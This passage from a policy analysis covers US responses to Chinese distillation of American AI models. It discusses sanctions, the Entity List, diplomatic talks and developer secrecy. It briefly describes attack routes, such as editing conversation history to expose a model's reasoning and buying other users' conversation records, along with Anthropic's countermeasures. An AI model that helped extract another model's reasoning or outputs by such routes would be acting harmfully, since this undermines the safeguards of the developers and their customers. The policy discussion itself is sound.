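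The November rule also abolished the classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created to control exports of some model weights. The government had never enforced it, so little changed in practice. Protecting the most valuable models still depends mainly on their owners.

Leading American developers have become much more secretive about their methods, as Cottier wanted. This delays rivals only until they find the methods themselves. The delay is probably shorter than the six months he guessed for GPT-3, because Chinese developers can learn from each other's technical reports, which American secrecy doesn't affect. Secrecy also hurts outside researchers, who can't check a company's safety claims without knowing how it built its model.

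Cottier wanted developers to ask, before releasing a result, whether they were really in a race to publish it. That is still good advice for an idea nobody else is close to finding, but it would achieve little for a method that several companies are already testing.

### Action against distillation

The US government has threatened more action against distillation than it has taken. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, and mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. But by mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the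 Entity List for distillation.

American officials had also raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a normal technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments (The Straits Times). The two countries could still agree to act against fraudulent accounts, which are easier to define than improper distillation.

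Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports sanctions and a congressional bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, saying these would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. The extra time would help only if American companies used it for safety despite competing most closely with one another. Anthropic, whose models are a main target of distillation, asked for tighter chip controls in July, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

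Sanctions would also conflict with other American policy. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, was among the ten companies that Washington had approved to buy H200s.

The companies' own defences are further along. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Such measures can stop direct collection, but they don't stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the harder route to close.

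If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, stopping it completely would add three to five months to the lag, by the same formula as before. That is an upper estimate, because no defence will stop all distillation and a follower can also distil open models. The measures mainly delay companies that depend on copying, and do little against a company that could train a strong model by itself. They also inconvenience honest customers, who see less of a model's reasoning and have to prove who they are.
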